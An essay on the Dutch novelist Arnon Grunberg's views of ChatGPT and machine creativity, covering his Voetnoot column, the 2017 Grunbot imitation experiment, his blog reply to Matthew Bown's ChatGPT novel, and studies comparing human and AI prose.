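# Arnon Grunberg on ChatGPT, literary creativity and authorship

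## Grunberg, his newspaper column and the program trained to imitate it

Arnon Grunberg, born in Amsterdam in 1971, is a Dutch novelist, essayist and columnist who lives in New York. He has commented on machines that write, both in print and in interviews. In 2017, five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a developer at the newspaper *de Volkskrant* trained two text generators on about 2,000 of Grunberg's columns, and Grunberg read some of the results aloud on video.

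Grunberg's first novel, *Blauwe maandagen* (*Blue Mondays*), came out in 1994, when he was 23. In 2010, critics, academics and writers polled by the magazine *De Groene Amsterdammer* chose his *Tirza*, about a father's obsessive love for his daughter, as the most important novel of the 21st century so far. He received the P.C. Hooft Award, the main Dutch prize for a body of work, in 2022. He also reports from inside institutions. He has travelled with Dutch troops in Afghanistan and Iraq and, according to VU Amsterdam's *Vrije Schrijver (Writer in Residence)*, the announcement of his current university post, has reported from slaughterhouses and psychiatric institutions.

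In 2000, Grunberg published a novel under the name Marek van der Jagt and won the Anton Wachter Prize for a first novel with it, six years after winning the same prize under his own name. According to *Arnon Grunberg*, a profile on a Dutch literary history site, he was recognised mainly by his style, with its short sentences, strong dialogue and witty digressions. The profile also lists very short paragraphs and absurd comparisons as typical of him. Readers could therefore identify his prose without his name on the cover, mostly by surface features that a program can count.

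### The Voetnoot

Grunberg's column *Voetnoot* (Dutch for "footnote") was about 150 words long and appeared at the bottom right of the front page of *de Volkskrant*. He wrote it daily from 29 March 2010 to 16 May 2018, according to the *Voetnoot* page on his website. In the blurb for BookBeat's collected edition, *Alle Voetnoten*, he recalls promising in the first column to supply the human comedy with footnotes. He suspects that people liked the series because it was short.

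The daily column therefore ended four and a half years before ChatGPT appeared, so none of Grunberg's writing about the chatbot comes from it. He still writes short columns for *de Volkskrant*. Since January 2026 he has also written a monthly column for another Dutch publication, *de Kanttekening*, as his site announced in *Nieuwe columnserie in de Kanttekening* (2026). His blog, much of it in English, is separate from these columns.

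In *Afgrond zonder vangnet*, a book-length study of Grunberg's work, the literary scholar Yra van Dijk (2018) sets out the recipe that many Voetnoten followed. Grunberg usually started from a political event or from something a person had said in a newspaper interview the weekend before. Next he gave a short verdict, such as "Sympathetic" or "An important point". Then he pushed the idea until it became absurd. In one column he proposed orgies for Muslims and Jews in the Netherlands and offered to take part himself, in the name of peace. These columns ended with an aphorism, often a warning, for example that a society which thinks forgiveness is for sissies will sooner or later implode.

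This recipe makes a single sentence poor evidence of what Grunberg believes. The orgies are clearly not a serious proposal, but the aphorisms are harder to judge, because he delivers them with a straight face and they may or may not be part of the joke. Van Dijk quotes a Voetnoot in which Grunberg, himself a daily newspaper columnist, claims to have nothing against opinions and then gives his expert opinion that people should keep theirs secret as far as possible, even when somebody pays them to have one.

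Not everything Grunberg writes is ironic. Van Dijk finds that the Voetnoten grew more moralistic over the years, especially about Europe, nationalism and populism. On the day of the 2014 European elections, Grunberg wrote that a vote against the European project was a vote for the fascists, which she treats as a plain political statement. She says his most outspoken opinions are on his blog, often without much argument. How literally to take a sentence of his depends on the subject, the year and where it appeared, and it helps to know whether he has said the same thing elsewhere.

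In May 2018, in the final instalment of his newspaper column Voetnoot, Grunberg wrote that the only thing worse than being replaceable is being irreplaceable. In the blurb he adds that he is convinced of it. Today the line looks like a comment on writing machines.

NL Club's more recent *From Audience Question to Published Column* shows how he turns an incident into a column. It documents a book club evening in New York on 26 March 2026. Near the end, Julie Meerschwam stood up. At 17 she had sent Grunberg a fan letter and received no answer. Three years later she found her rare surname in his second novel, given to a smelly, grumbling old housekeeper. Grunberg told her that he usually takes names from death notices, a first name from one and a surname from another, but that this name was different because his mother used to talk about a Mrs Meerschwam. He did not remember the letter but said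 it might have influenced him unconsciously, calling himself "enough of a Freudian" to take that seriously.

The column, dated 31 March, runs to about 270 words in Dutch, nearly twice the length of the old format. Grunberg keeps the question, the death notices and his mother. He leaves out Freud and the unconscious, which a literary critic would probably have kept. He replaces them with a letter that Meerschwam handed him afterwards, asking for a talented and fragrant character of her own, and ends with the mock-sinister suggestion that things will go badly for him if he refuses. The column follows only half of the old recipe, with an incident at the start and an absurd turn at the end but no verdict or aphorism. He drew on a conversation from a few days earlier and a memory of his mother, neither of which was in any archive of his columns.

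### Grunbot

Van Dijk briefly mentions that the form of the Voetnoten was so recognisable that *de Volkskrant* had a "Grunbot" made, an algorithm for producing them, and that the results were mostly absurd. Hay Kranen, a newsroom developer at the paper from 2015 to 2018, made it. He dates Grunbot to 2017 on a portfolio page about those years, titled *de Volkskrant*. Grunbot was therefore an in-house project, and it began while Grunberg was still writing his daily front-page column.

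In *Grunbot*, Kranen asks whether a neural network could generate Grunberg's daily columns. Kranen trained two generators, a neural network and a Markov chain, on all of the roughly 2,000 columns that existed at the time, and generated hundreds of new ones. In the resulting video, Grunberg reads a selection of the best. Kranen does not say which generator produced the texts in the video.

At 150 words each, 2,000 columns come to about 300,000 words, which is very little for a text generator. Inct's *Giphart en computer gaan samen schrijven* (2017) reported that the novelist Ronald Giphart announced in June 2017 that he would write with a computer holding 10,000 Dutch-language books, about a billion words. Giphart's machine had more than 3,000 times as much text as Grunbot, but it could still write only a few paragraphs, not a book.

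### How the two generators work

A Markov chain is a process in which the next step depends only on the present state and not on how the process got there. For text, the simplest version takes the current word as the state. The program goes through the source once and counts, for every word, which words come directly after it. Suppose that "peace" occurs ten times in the columns, and that the next word is "is" six times, "remains" three times and "bores" once. (These counts are invented.) Dividing by ten turns them into probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. In general:

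P(next word is *v*, given current word *u*) = (number of times *v* follows *u*) / (number of times any word follows *u*)

The program writes by drawing a random number between 0 and 1. It prints "is" if the number is below 0.6, "remains" if it is from 0.6 to 0.9, and "bores" if it is higher. It then looks up the list of successors for the word it just printed and draws again, repeating this until the text is long enough.

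With one word of context the output falls apart quickly, since each pair of neighbouring words is plausible and nothing holds the sentence together. The usual remedy is to make the last two or three words the state. But in a source of only 300,000 words most three-word sequences occur once. A sequence that occurs once has one successor, with probability 1, so the program copies Grunberg word for word until it reaches a sequence that he continued in more than one way, and there it may jump to another column. The result is the start of one Grunberg sentence joined to the end of another. (His own method for naming characters, with its two death notices, is not so different.)

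Kranen calls the second generator a "recursive neural network (RNN)", but almost certainly meant "recurrent". RNN is the standard abbreviation for recurrent networks, as in Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková, *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, and they were the neural networks usually used to generate text at the time. A recursive network is a different design that combines words along the branches of a tree, such as the grammatical structure of a sentence.

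A recurrent network reads text one unit at a time, either a word or a character. It keeps a list of numbers, called its hidden state, and at every step it computes a new state from the old one and the unit it has just read. From the new state it calculates a probability for each possible next unit. During training, the program repeatedly compares these probabilities with what Grunberg wrote next and slightly adjusts the network's internal weights to make the correct unit more likely. To write, the program draws a unit according to the probabilities, feeds it back in and draws again, as in the Markov chain.

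The one-word Markov chain considers only the current word, so "peace" always leads to the same 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. In the network, the probabilities can also depend on whether the sentence began with Israel or with a marriage, because the hidden state retains traces of earlier words. The network can also give some probability to a combination that never occurs in the source, where the simple chain gives zero. In practice, though, the traces of earlier words fade, and a basic recurrent network has trouble connecting the end of a 150-word column to its beginning.

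For a small project in 2017, a neural network probably differed less from a Markov chain than its name suggests. Tiňo and colleagues found that, even before training, recurrent networks with small initial weights sort their input into groups that match the contexts of a Markov model. Data Science Central's *Is deep learning a Markov chain in disguise?* took up the same question after a widely read post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy on text generated by recurrent networks. The article presented a character-by-character Markov chain run on Shakespeare and invited readers to guess which snippets came from which model.

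ChatGPT also works by predicting what comes next, but it differs from both of Grunbot's generators in scale, design and use. It was preceded by GPT-3, which the science journalist Bennie Mols (2020) described as a machine that takes a piece of a story, poem or essay and writes the continuation it rates as most likely. ChatGPT followed on 30 November 2022. Mols (2025) explains that such systems can hold a dialogue and carry out instructions because they have learned from human feedback as well as enormous quantities of text. A recurrent network compresses everything it has read into one running state, whereas ChatGPT's underlying model can draw directly on every earlier word of the conversation and easily handles a text of 150 words. It also doesn't need to be trained specifically on Grunberg. A user can paste in the day's news and ask for a column in Grunberg's manner, and the result will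 draw on the writing of a great many people, while Grunbot had only Grunberg's writing to draw on.

### How good was the imitation?

Grunbot is decent evidence that a program can copy the surface features of a Voetnoot. Kranen got enough usable text from two simple generators to fill a video, and Grunberg was willing to read it out.

It is weak evidence for anything more, mainly because Kranen generated hundreds of texts and the video contains some of the best. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that one text in fifty was any good. Three hundred texts would then yield six good ones, which might be enough for a short video, even though the generator failed 98 percent of the time. Van Dijk's remark that the output was mostly absurd is consistent with a high failure rate. Throwing out bad drafts is a large part of writing, so whoever chose the texts was also doing some of a writer's work.

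The genre also helped the program. A real Voetnoot was supposed to turn absurd about two-thirds of the way through, so a reader who knows Grunberg may mistake the program's nonsense for a deliberate provocation. When Grunberg reads the text aloud, a nonsensical sentence sounds intentional because he is its supposed author.

Kranen reports no blind test. A fair one would ask regular readers of the paper to tell a random sample of the output from real, little-known Voetnoten. A score near 50 percent would mean that they could not tell the difference. The tester would also need to search the output for passages copied verbatim from the 2,000 originals, because a Markov chain with a long context could pass the test by quoting them.

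Even if Grunbot passed, it would still skip the first step of Van Dijk's recipe, because a Voetnoot began with the news. Grunbot's only material was columns Grunberg had already published, so it could rearrange his old reactions to old events but could not respond to that morning's paper. ChatGPT does not have this limit, which is one reason we can infer little from the 2017 results about what a current model could do with the same assignment.

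### *Het bestand*

Grunberg had already taken part in an experiment on creativity, in which scientists monitored him as he wrote *Het bestand* (2015), a novel whose title can mean either "the file" or "the truce". They recorded his brain activity with electrodes on the scalp, along with his heartbeat and the electrical conductance of his skin, which changes with arousal. They also captured his screen as he typed and had him fill in questionnaires about his feelings, so that they could match emotionally charged passages to his physical state when he wrote them. In October and November 2015, researchers at the University of Amsterdam measured volunteers' brain activity as they read the novel. Measurements like these can show that a writer was agitated during a particular paragraph, but not whether the paragraph was good or new, and with one author and one book there is nothing to compare them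 with. In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, Grunberg discussed whether machines can learn creativity in an interview for the Dutch research organisation TNO, *Arnon Grunberg on AI, creativity and morality* (2022).

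## What Grunberg has written about ChatGPT in his column and on his blog

Grunberg's daily column, Voetnoot, ended in 2018, before ChatGPT existed. The columns he started afterwards were on other subjects. In the autumn of 2018 he made short pieces for the Dutch broadcaster VPRO on modernity, intimacy, the ego, and pubic hair and conflict management. According to *Nieuwe columnserie in de Kanttekening*, his columns there in 2026 include one on Trump's policies and one on a dinner conversation with an Iranian scientist. The best written evidence of his view of ChatGPT is one short blog entry in English. He may also have mentioned chatbots elsewhere on his blog, or in the short columns he still writes for *de Volkskrant*.

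In *Red hair*, an entry also headed "Chapters", Grunberg responds to a *Times Literary Supplement* article by Matthew Bown, an art dealer who had asked ChatGPT to write him a novel. Grunberg quotes two long passages from Bown and adds 87 words of his own. The entry is undated but must be later than ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. The quality of the novel suggests an early version of the chatbot, so a reasonable guess is that Bown's experiment took place in 2023 or 2024.

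### Bown's novel

Bown had recently started drawing a state pension. He says he was sitting in a café in Tel Aviv, wondering how to fill his time, when he decided to spend a couple of hours on a first novel. He gave ChatGPT an outline in which he and the writer Zinovy Zinik join forces to depose a dictator, with the philosopher Nina Power as the romantic interest. In ChatGPT's plot, the three of them exhibit the dictator's art collection, which reveals such horrors that the regime collapses. Power has red hair, piercing green eyes, a leather jacket and a manifesto for the country's future. The novel has three chapters and is 1,278 words long.

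An ordinary novel of 80,000 words is more than sixty times as long. But length is the less interesting failure, since it was partly due to how the product worked. A chatbot answers in a single reply, and early versions of ChatGPT could process only a few thousand words at a time, including both question and answer. A user who wanted a full-length book had to ask for it in pieces, and by the later chapters the first ones no longer fit within that limit.

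Bown joked that ChatGPT might know more than we do about declining attention spans. Grunberg had little reason to object to short texts, since he notes in the BookBeat blurb that the Voetnoot served even people who have trouble concentrating on a text. Bown's novel is about as long as eight or nine Voetnoten.

Bown notes that ChatGPT never specifies the horrors, although the plot depends on them. This is a more serious problem. If pictures bring down a government, the reader needs to see at least one of them. Calling a collection horrifying is easier than inventing a picture that could have that effect, and ChatGPT didn't invent one. The leather jacket is similarly generic and would suit the heroine of almost any thriller.

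As the text appeared a few words at a time, Bown wondered whether ChatGPT was composing it on the spot or gradually displaying a finished novel already in its memory. The first is closer to the truth, because ChatGPT, like Grunbot, builds a text one small piece at a time. It may prepare for some words before producing them, but it has no complete novel stored.

This also explains why a user can repeat a question and get an entirely different answer, which Bown calls one of the glories of ChatGPT. Suppose each word in a second draft had a 95 percent chance of matching the first draft, an invented and generous figure. The chance of getting the same 1,278 words again would be 0.95 to the power 1,278, or about 3 in 10^29. In practice the drafts diverge even faster, because one different word near the start changes the probabilities of everything after it.

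In the second passage that Grunberg quotes, Bown does repeat a question, and this time he gets a story in ten parts. A "shameless duo" make up with a café owner and use a recipe to benefit humankind. The dish, an Austrian broth with strips of pancake, becomes known as "Peaceful Frittatensuppe". A new café called Recipe for Peace opens, and prominent people meet there to discuss important issues. Since the answers vary this much, a single draft is weak evidence of what even that version of ChatGPT could do. Bown wanted something to do with his afternoon and doesn't seem to have been looking for evidence.

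### Grunberg's comment

Grunberg's 87 words closely follow the formula that Yra van Dijk described for the Voetnoot. He starts from something in a newspaper and gives a short verdict, calling it "slightly pathetic" that people so enjoy finding out how badly ChatGPT writes novels. Then he turns absurd, writing that the café and the soup are useful additions to human culture and that he can imagine a successful punk band named after the soup, Frittatensuppe. He ends with a warning: "Waiting for a pogrom against the machines."

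Grunberg understands why people dread losing even their "so-called creativity" to a machine, but he calls fear "the mother of the grudge" and expects no good to come of it. He says ChatGPT is "just an ideal scapegoat".

The order of Grunberg's sentences implies a step he doesn't state. People fear that a machine can do what they thought only they could do, and the fear turns into resentment, which they direct at ChatGPT because it is available. So when they laugh at its bad novel, they are enjoying a rival's humiliation, and we learn little about the novel from their laughter. On this reading, Grunberg is writing about status more than literature, which fits the words he uses to introduce Bown's article, "On glory and humiliation".

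The original scapegoat is in Leviticus, where a priest lays the people's sins on an innocent goat and sends it into the wilderness. ChatGPT suits the role in some ways, since it is well known and has no friends or family to defend it. Grunberg's mother survived Auschwitz, and he will not have used the word "pogrom" carelessly. He seems unlikely to be worried about a chatbot's feelings. A pogrom against machines has no human victims, so his concern is probably with the crowd, and he probably means that people who get used to looking for a culprit are dangerous whoever the culprit is.

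Grunberg doesn't claim that human beings have something ChatGPT lacks or give any reason to prefer a novel by a person, which is striking for a novelist with his record. He calls human creativity "so-called", which even suggests that people overrated it before ChatGPT came along. If he meant what he wrote in the last Voetnoot, he thinks being irreplaceable is worse than the replacement people fear.

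His joke about the soup also bears on originality. The words "peaceful" and "Frittatensuppe" are not new, but their combination may well be, and Grunberg counts it as an addition to human culture although it comes from a machine's story. Taken literally, this means that the origin of a phrase matters less than whether people can do something with it. Bown picked this one out of a ten-part story, and Grunberg picked it out of Bown's article and added the band. As with the Grunbot video, human beings did the choosing. The phrase is funny mainly because the story is so earnest about soup, and nothing in the passage suggests that the humour was planned.

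### Is the laughter really fear?

Bown is a poor example of the fear Grunberg describes. He is an art dealer with a pension who had never written a novel, so he has very little to lose from a machine that writes them. He also laughs at himself at least as much as at ChatGPT. He reports that a waitress suggested the best way to sell his work on scatological art might be to turn the book itself into a coffee table, and he says he is humbled that Power got a manifesto as well as a love affair.

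A simpler explanation for the delight is that the novel is funny. A novel shorter than many newspaper articles, in which a dictator loses power because of an exhibition, would make people laugh whoever had written it. Grunberg knows this kind of fun firsthand because he read Grunbot's columns aloud. Nobody needed to be afraid of Grunbot to enjoy them.

Grunberg does write "we", so his target is probably the readers of articles like Bown's, himself included, more than Bown. He gives no evidence that their delight comes from fear, but the claim could be tested. If it is true, professional novelists should enjoy a machine's failures more than dentists do, even after allowing for novelists' greater interest in novels. Both groups should also laugh harder at a bad story when they believe a machine wrote it than when they believe a person did. The second comparison is the better test because only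 the supposed author changes.

### Mockery and later models

A stronger reason to distrust the mockery, which Grunberg doesn't give, is that a bad novel from an early chatbot shows very little about later chatbots. In *The Part About the Machines*, Tipismana Urbano (2026) writes about *Donde el agua trabaja*, an award-winning novel by the Peruvian writer David Silva Rojas. In the autumn of 2026, the Spanish newspaper *El País* reported that, according to the AI detector Pangram, the book was 99 percent AI-generated.

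Detectors sometimes flag human prose, so their results are not proof. How much weight a result deserves depends partly on why someone ran the test. If a detector wrongly flags one human novel in a thousand, a mistake is unlikely when a journalist checks a single book because its prose seems suspicious. But a mistake is quite likely when people check a thousand prizewinners and report only the one that comes out positive. Even a correct result concerns only the wording, not who devised the plot, how many drafts someone threw away, or who decided that the book was finished.

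If Pangram is right, though, a machine wrote nearly all the prose of an award-winning novel, which is much more than three chapters and a leather jacket. Nobody would have needed a detector for Bown's novel.

The case resembles the prize Grunberg won as Marek van der Jagt. His style gave him away, and a detector also relies on features of the text. But Grunberg had written every sentence of Van der Jagt's work himself and could answer for it. If a program wrote 99 percent of a book, the person named on the cover can still answer for it, as an editor or a publisher can, but in a weaker sense than a novelist usually does.

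Progress of this kind supports Grunberg when he dismisses laughter at machine-written novels, but not when he dismisses the fear of being replaced. While machines could write only feeble novels, people had little reason to fear replacement, and laughing at the novels did no harm. Once a machine can write a book that wins prizes, the fear looks more sensible than the laughter. Grunberg dismisses both in the same few lines, as if they were one attitude.

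### Fear for income

He also discusses only the fear that a machine could replace human creativity, not writers' fear that they will no longer be able to earn a living. *Fiction writers fear the rise of AI*, an Associated Press report from August 2023, mentions both. That summer, more than 10,000 writers endorsed an open letter from the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, asking AI companies to get permission for the copyrighted work they used, or to pay for it.

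This letter is hard to see as scapegoating, because a scapegoat takes the blame for what others did, and the letter concerns what the companies themselves were doing. It is also addressed to the companies, not the chatbot, and contains a demand they could meet, whereas someone with a grudge is usually harder to satisfy. Some of the 10,000 may well have resented ChatGPT too, but we can't infer that from their signatures.

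Such complaints have also done some good. In *We've already given up on novels*, the novelist Shriver (2026) describes learning in late 2025 that her work might be covered by a class-action settlement with Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. The writers in the case had never given permission for the use of their books. Eleven of Shriver's were involved, at about $3,000 each, so she could expect up to $33,000 before costs and fees. She is plainly annoyed, and calls the system that took in her novels a leviathan. Grunberg might well call that a grudge, though she gives a reason for it and may be compensated.

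The settlement pays for what happened to existing books, while the fear of losing income is about future ones. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a writer earns $20,000 a year from writing and sees a 30 percent chance that machine-written text will halve it. The expected loss is $3,000 a year, so a single payment of $3,000 would cover the first year. A writer can make this calculation without resenting anybody, and can be right to worry before losing any income.

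Columnists may have more to fear from chatbots than novelists do, because a chatbot that struggles with a novel can still produce 150 competent words. Grunberg has less to fear than most, since people read the Voetnoot partly to find out what he thought, and a newspaper can't get that from a chatbot, however well it imitates him. An unknown beginner who lives on short commissions has no such protection. Grunberg finds the fear of replacement slightly pathetic, which is probably easier for him because he has won the P.C. Hooft Award.

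His remark works better as advice about mockery than as a judgement on frightened writers. Laughing at Bown's novel earned nobody any money, got no novelist a better contract and helped nobody understand the machine. Writers can fear the machine and still be interested in how it works. The Associated Press found novelists who were putting AI into their fiction, including one who was both frightened and fascinated by it.

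Grunberg values that kind of interest. In *Vrije Schrijver Arnon Grunberg*, an October 2026 interview with Advalvas, the magazine that covers VU Amsterdam, he called curiosity a fundamental attitude to life and said that whoever loses it is old and dead. He also said that the main point of interviewing someone is to find out something you didn't know. He was not talking about AI, but the same standard applies to Bown's readers, who find out nothing new if they expect a machine to write a bad novel and are delighted when it does.

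## What Grunberg says in interviews about machine creativity, and how it holds up

Grunberg gave his fullest account of machine creativity in the TNO interview of 27 September 2022 with its chief scientific officer, Peter Werkhoven, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. He said he had once predicted that a machine would win the Nobel Prize for literature in sixty or seventy years. He didn't know whether the time frame was right, but could well imagine it happening.

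Grunberg thought that for the time being machines could come close to human writers but would struggle with language, because it is "so illogical, irregular and ambiguous". If they ever mastered it, he said, people would have to become "immensely humble". He added that anyone who expects machines to write novels and symphonies may also expect them to become our masters, as we are the masters of pets and livestock.

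Werkhoven suggested that creativity would be hard to explain to AI. Grunberg agreed, and said that artists find it difficult to explain their own decisions, which are associative, intuitive and irrational. He saw no need for them to try, because "the product speaks for itself", whereas a court always has to explain a penalty. Grunberg also thought that a fair judge must be able to reach a different decision, so a machine programmed always to show mercy would not really be merciful. He could imagine a merciful machine that, faced with an inhuman choice, preferred to destroy itself. He concluded that a machine would need the capacity to suffer before it could replace people in moral decisions, but he did not set this condition for replacing novelists.

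He also warned against blaming AI for human choices, comparing this to the magical thinking of people who attribute their own decisions to the gods. "No, for the time being, we are the ones who did it," he said. His later blog entry also treats ChatGPT as a scapegoat, but for the people who fear it rather than those who use it.

### Did language hold out?

In texts of a page or two, language was a much weaker barrier than Grunberg expected. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, set 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes against versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from about 2024. Each had to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, among them Salman Rushdie, Annie Ernaux and Han Kang. Judges then compared a human excerpt with a machine excerpt, without knowing which was which,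 and chose the better written one and the one closer to the author's style. The judges were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers. Together they made 10,920 judgements.

At first the chatbots got only instructions and some examples. Then the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on the complete works of one author at a time, for 30 authors. Kranen had tried something similar with Grunbot, but his generators also had to learn Dutch from the columns.

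How often readers chose the machine's excerpt:

| Readers | Question | Instructions and examples | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Closer in style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers | Better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers | Closer in style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers | Better written | 57% | 70% |

The fine-tuning percentages are the researchers' estimates. The others follow from their odds ratios, which are easy to misread. If readers choose the machine with probability *p*, the odds for the machine are *p*/(1 − *p*) and the odds for the human are the inverse. Dividing one by the other gives:

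odds ratio = (*p* / (1 − *p*))²

After fine-tuning, the trained writers judging style chose the machine's text about three times out of four. The corresponding odds ratio of 8.16 can make their preference seem stronger than it was.

Before fine-tuning, trained writers clearly preferred human prose, as Grunberg would have expected. Fine-tuning eliminated this advantage at a median cost of $81 per author. It also removed many of the clichés that make machine prose recognizable. The AI detector Pangram flagged 97 percent of the excerpts from the ordinary chatbots and 3 percent of those from the fine-tuned models.

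Grunberg's reason for expecting difficulty would apply better to a program that follows grammatical rules. A language model learns from examples, so it can pick up an irregular expression if people use it often enough, and the surrounding words usually show what an ambiguous expression means. The writer and AI consultant Jens Meijen makes a better objection in Boekman's *AI en literatuur*. He argues that a model flattens the language and cuts away whatever is unusual because it favours probable words. That fairly describes much chatbot prose, but fine-tuning changes which words are probable, so a model trained on Grunberg would come to favour his oddities.

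On the day of the TNO interview, The Low Countries' *Writer Arnon Grunberg Awarded Johannes Vermeer Prize* (2022) quoted a jury that called Grunberg's voice "frequently imitated but inimitable". Chakrabarty and colleagues did not test whether any author is inimitable, because they compared machines only with other imitators. Rushdie, for example, did not submit an excerpt of his own. Someone also had to invent each style before a machine could learn it, so the results are better evidence about imitation than about originality.

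Less formal tests have had similar results. According to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*, the fantasy author Mark Lawrence put eight stories of about 350 words on his blog, four by AI and four by well-known authors. The 964 people who voted couldn't reliably tell them apart and preferred the AI stories. In *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, the journalist Max Read accepts that people probably do prefer AI art, but says this is because people prefer bad art. That can't be the full explanation, because the trained writers also preferred the machine's writing once the model was fine-tuned, though by a smaller margin than general readers did.

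A bigger limitation is length, since 450 words is only about three Voetnoten. *StoryScope* (2026) compared human and AI stories of about 5,000 words by their narrative choices instead of their wording. The stories from five AI models clustered tightly together, while the human ones were more unusual. A classifier could still separate the two groups after the researchers edited the style, scoring 93.9 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. A story typical of AI can still be good, but if AI stories keep repeating the same narrative choices, later ones will add little to those before them.

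Translation is a more direct test of Grunberg's point about ambiguity, since translators regularly deal with ambiguous sentences. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), keen readers compared human and AI translations of 8,000-word book excerpts. They preferred the human version in 522 of 772 close-reading comparisons (about two-thirds). When they read for immersion, they preferred it in 19 of 30 cases, which is weak evidence because chance alone would produce a result at least that high about one time in ten.

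So sixty or seventy years looks far too long for the prose. To win the Nobel Prize, a machine would need to sustain that quality over whole books, and the jury would have to be willing to honour it. AI-generated text may also appear unannounced in prizewinning books by human authors. Philippe Jaenada won the Prix Goncourt, the leading French literary prize, on 3 November 2026. The next day, according to kulturport.hu's *A ChatGPT is besegített az idei Goncourt-díjas regénybe* (2026), he said that he had used ChatGPT three times for the novel and hidden one AI-generated sentence in it.

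Grunberg believes that the writer ultimately decides what the final text looks like, according to Meijerink (2024), in *Arnon Grunberg and Adbelkader Benali on Libris Literature Award*. He was talking about editors, not AI, at a literary evening in Amsterdam in February 2024. But if making that decision is what counts as authorship, the sentence is Jaenada's, because he chose to put it there. *De Groene Amsterdammer* is stricter, and in November 2026 it adopted a protocol that rejects writing with AI altogether, according to van Bruggen (2026), in *De Groene Amsterdammer wijst schrijven met AI volledig af in nieuw protocol*.

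### Does the product speak for itself?

When Grunberg said that the product speaks for itself, he meant that a novelist, unlike a judge, does not have to explain each decision. He still seems to dislike giving such explanations. In October 2026 he told Advalvas that it is very hard to talk about novels, and his interviewer recalled his earlier remark that writers who have to explain their texts feel obliged to tell polite lies. The origin of a text can still matter even if the text needs no explanation, just as it matters who sent a love letter.

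Grunberg also doesn't leave everything to the product. Before an interview with the newspaper *Het Parool* in 2026, he asked whether the interview would rule out a review of his book *Himmler in New York*, and it did. According to van Bruggen (2026), in *Wie in Het Parool wordt geïnterviewd, wordt niet meer gerecenseerd*, he said that without reviews you might as well throw your book into a bottomless pit.

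Taken literally, though, the phrase means that everything that counts is in the finished text. If so, having a human author can't be part of a text's value, and a reader who admires a page has no reason to think less of it after learning that a machine wrote it.

Writers do seem to change their minds. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) interviewed 21 writers who had judged excerpts in a blind comparison and then learned that they had preferred some by AI. Many lost confidence in their own taste, which resembles the humility that Grunberg predicted. They also began to value writing for its process and intention instead of its aesthetic quality. This new standard may be right, but it would be more convincing coming from readers with no career at stake, because these writers adopted it just after learning that they had preferred some AI writing by the old one.

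Ordinary readers care less. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 Americans one of two 200-word stories, both by Claude, and varied only the author line. On a scale from 1 to 7, the stories averaged 4.72 with a human name, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with no author line, differences that could easily be chance. Yet readers guessed that the stories with a human name had taken about 148 minutes to write and those with an AI label about 6. In a series of experiments with ChatGPT's writing described in the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, disclosing the use of AI lowered readers' evaluations by 6.2 percent on average. The results are compatible, because the gap between Todasco and Cesare's human and AI labels is about 4 percent, and their sample was too small to detect an effect of that size.

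A penalty of a few percent suggests that when people rate a short story by a stranger, they mostly rate the text. The novelist Thomas Heerma van Voss instead defended the human input behind a text in his 2026 Abraham Kuyper Lecture, which concluded his year as VU Amsterdam's writer in residence, the post Grunberg now holds. AI can produce a novel as long as *Anna Karenina* in a few minutes, whereas Tolstoy reportedly took about four years. According to VU Amsterdam's *Resisting Artificial Intelligence Through a Story of One's Own* (2026), Heerma van Voss answered the question of why anyone should still write, or read human authors, with a plea for the personal and imperfect, for "rough-edged art and human input". He pointed out that Tolstoy had to write weaker prose before he could write *Anna Karenina*.

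That is a good reason to write, and to let students write badly, but it gives readers no reason to prefer the result. Roughness doesn't give them much reason either, because it is a feature of the text that a machine can learn from a rough-edged author's work.

The art historian Klazina Botke, who responded to the lecture, said that people would rather look at a Rembrandt than at an equally beautiful copy by an unknown pupil, because knowing who made a work and how changes the way we see it. If she is right, the product never speaks entirely for itself. But she describes a preference, which someone who took Grunberg's phrase literally could call snobbery.

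Afterwards, a visitor put Heerma van Voss's questions to ChatGPT, which replied that pressing a button cannot replace the authentic human voice. This reply is worthless as testimony, though the argument is no better or worse for coming from a chatbot.

Grunberg values literature partly as testimony. In Van der Linden's interview with him in *Op verhaal komen*, he says that the novels he loved when he was young make a reader less lonely, because you realise that other people have thought as you do and struggled with similar things. He made much the same point in Nedeljnik's *Intervju Arnon Grunberg* (2024). The origin of a text matters for this kind of comfort, even if it doesn't improve the prose. A machine can describe loneliness well enough to move a reader, but its text isn't evidence that the author was ever lonely. Some of the people a model learned from must have been lonely, and Meijen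 quotes a story by an OpenAI model whose narrator calls itself a democracy of ghosts. But a reader can't tell whether any of those people ever had the thought on the page.

The linguist Marc van Oostendorp enjoys working with a chatbot but reaches a similar view. In *That's Why I Happily Write With My Chatbot*, Van Oostendorp (2024) asks it to be a "very strict editor" and weighs its remarks as he would a human editor's. He lets it write only in genres where it writes better than he does, such as emails that summarise reviewers' comments, and he checks and adjusts the result. He can imagine readers subscribing to one person's ideas in another person's style. Yet he expects human writers to survive, even if computers have better ideas and express them better, because people want to connect with creators who have childhood memories and a fear of death.

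He compares this with chess, which Grunberg had also raised with Werkhoven as an example of a creative sport. Computers beat everyone, and chess is thriving because people enjoy playing each other. But a chess player who secretly consults a computer is cheating, while novelists have no agreed rule against it, and Jaenada's readers could not have known about his sentence. Not every reader wants human company, either. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) found that more than a third of the chatbot conversations it studied involved generating fiction, including original stories, role play and erotica. Those users knew they were asking a machine to write.

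### From novelist to master

Grunberg was careful about the idea of machines as masters, saying only that people who believe in machine novelists "may also think" it. Even so, getting from the first belief to the second takes several more premises.

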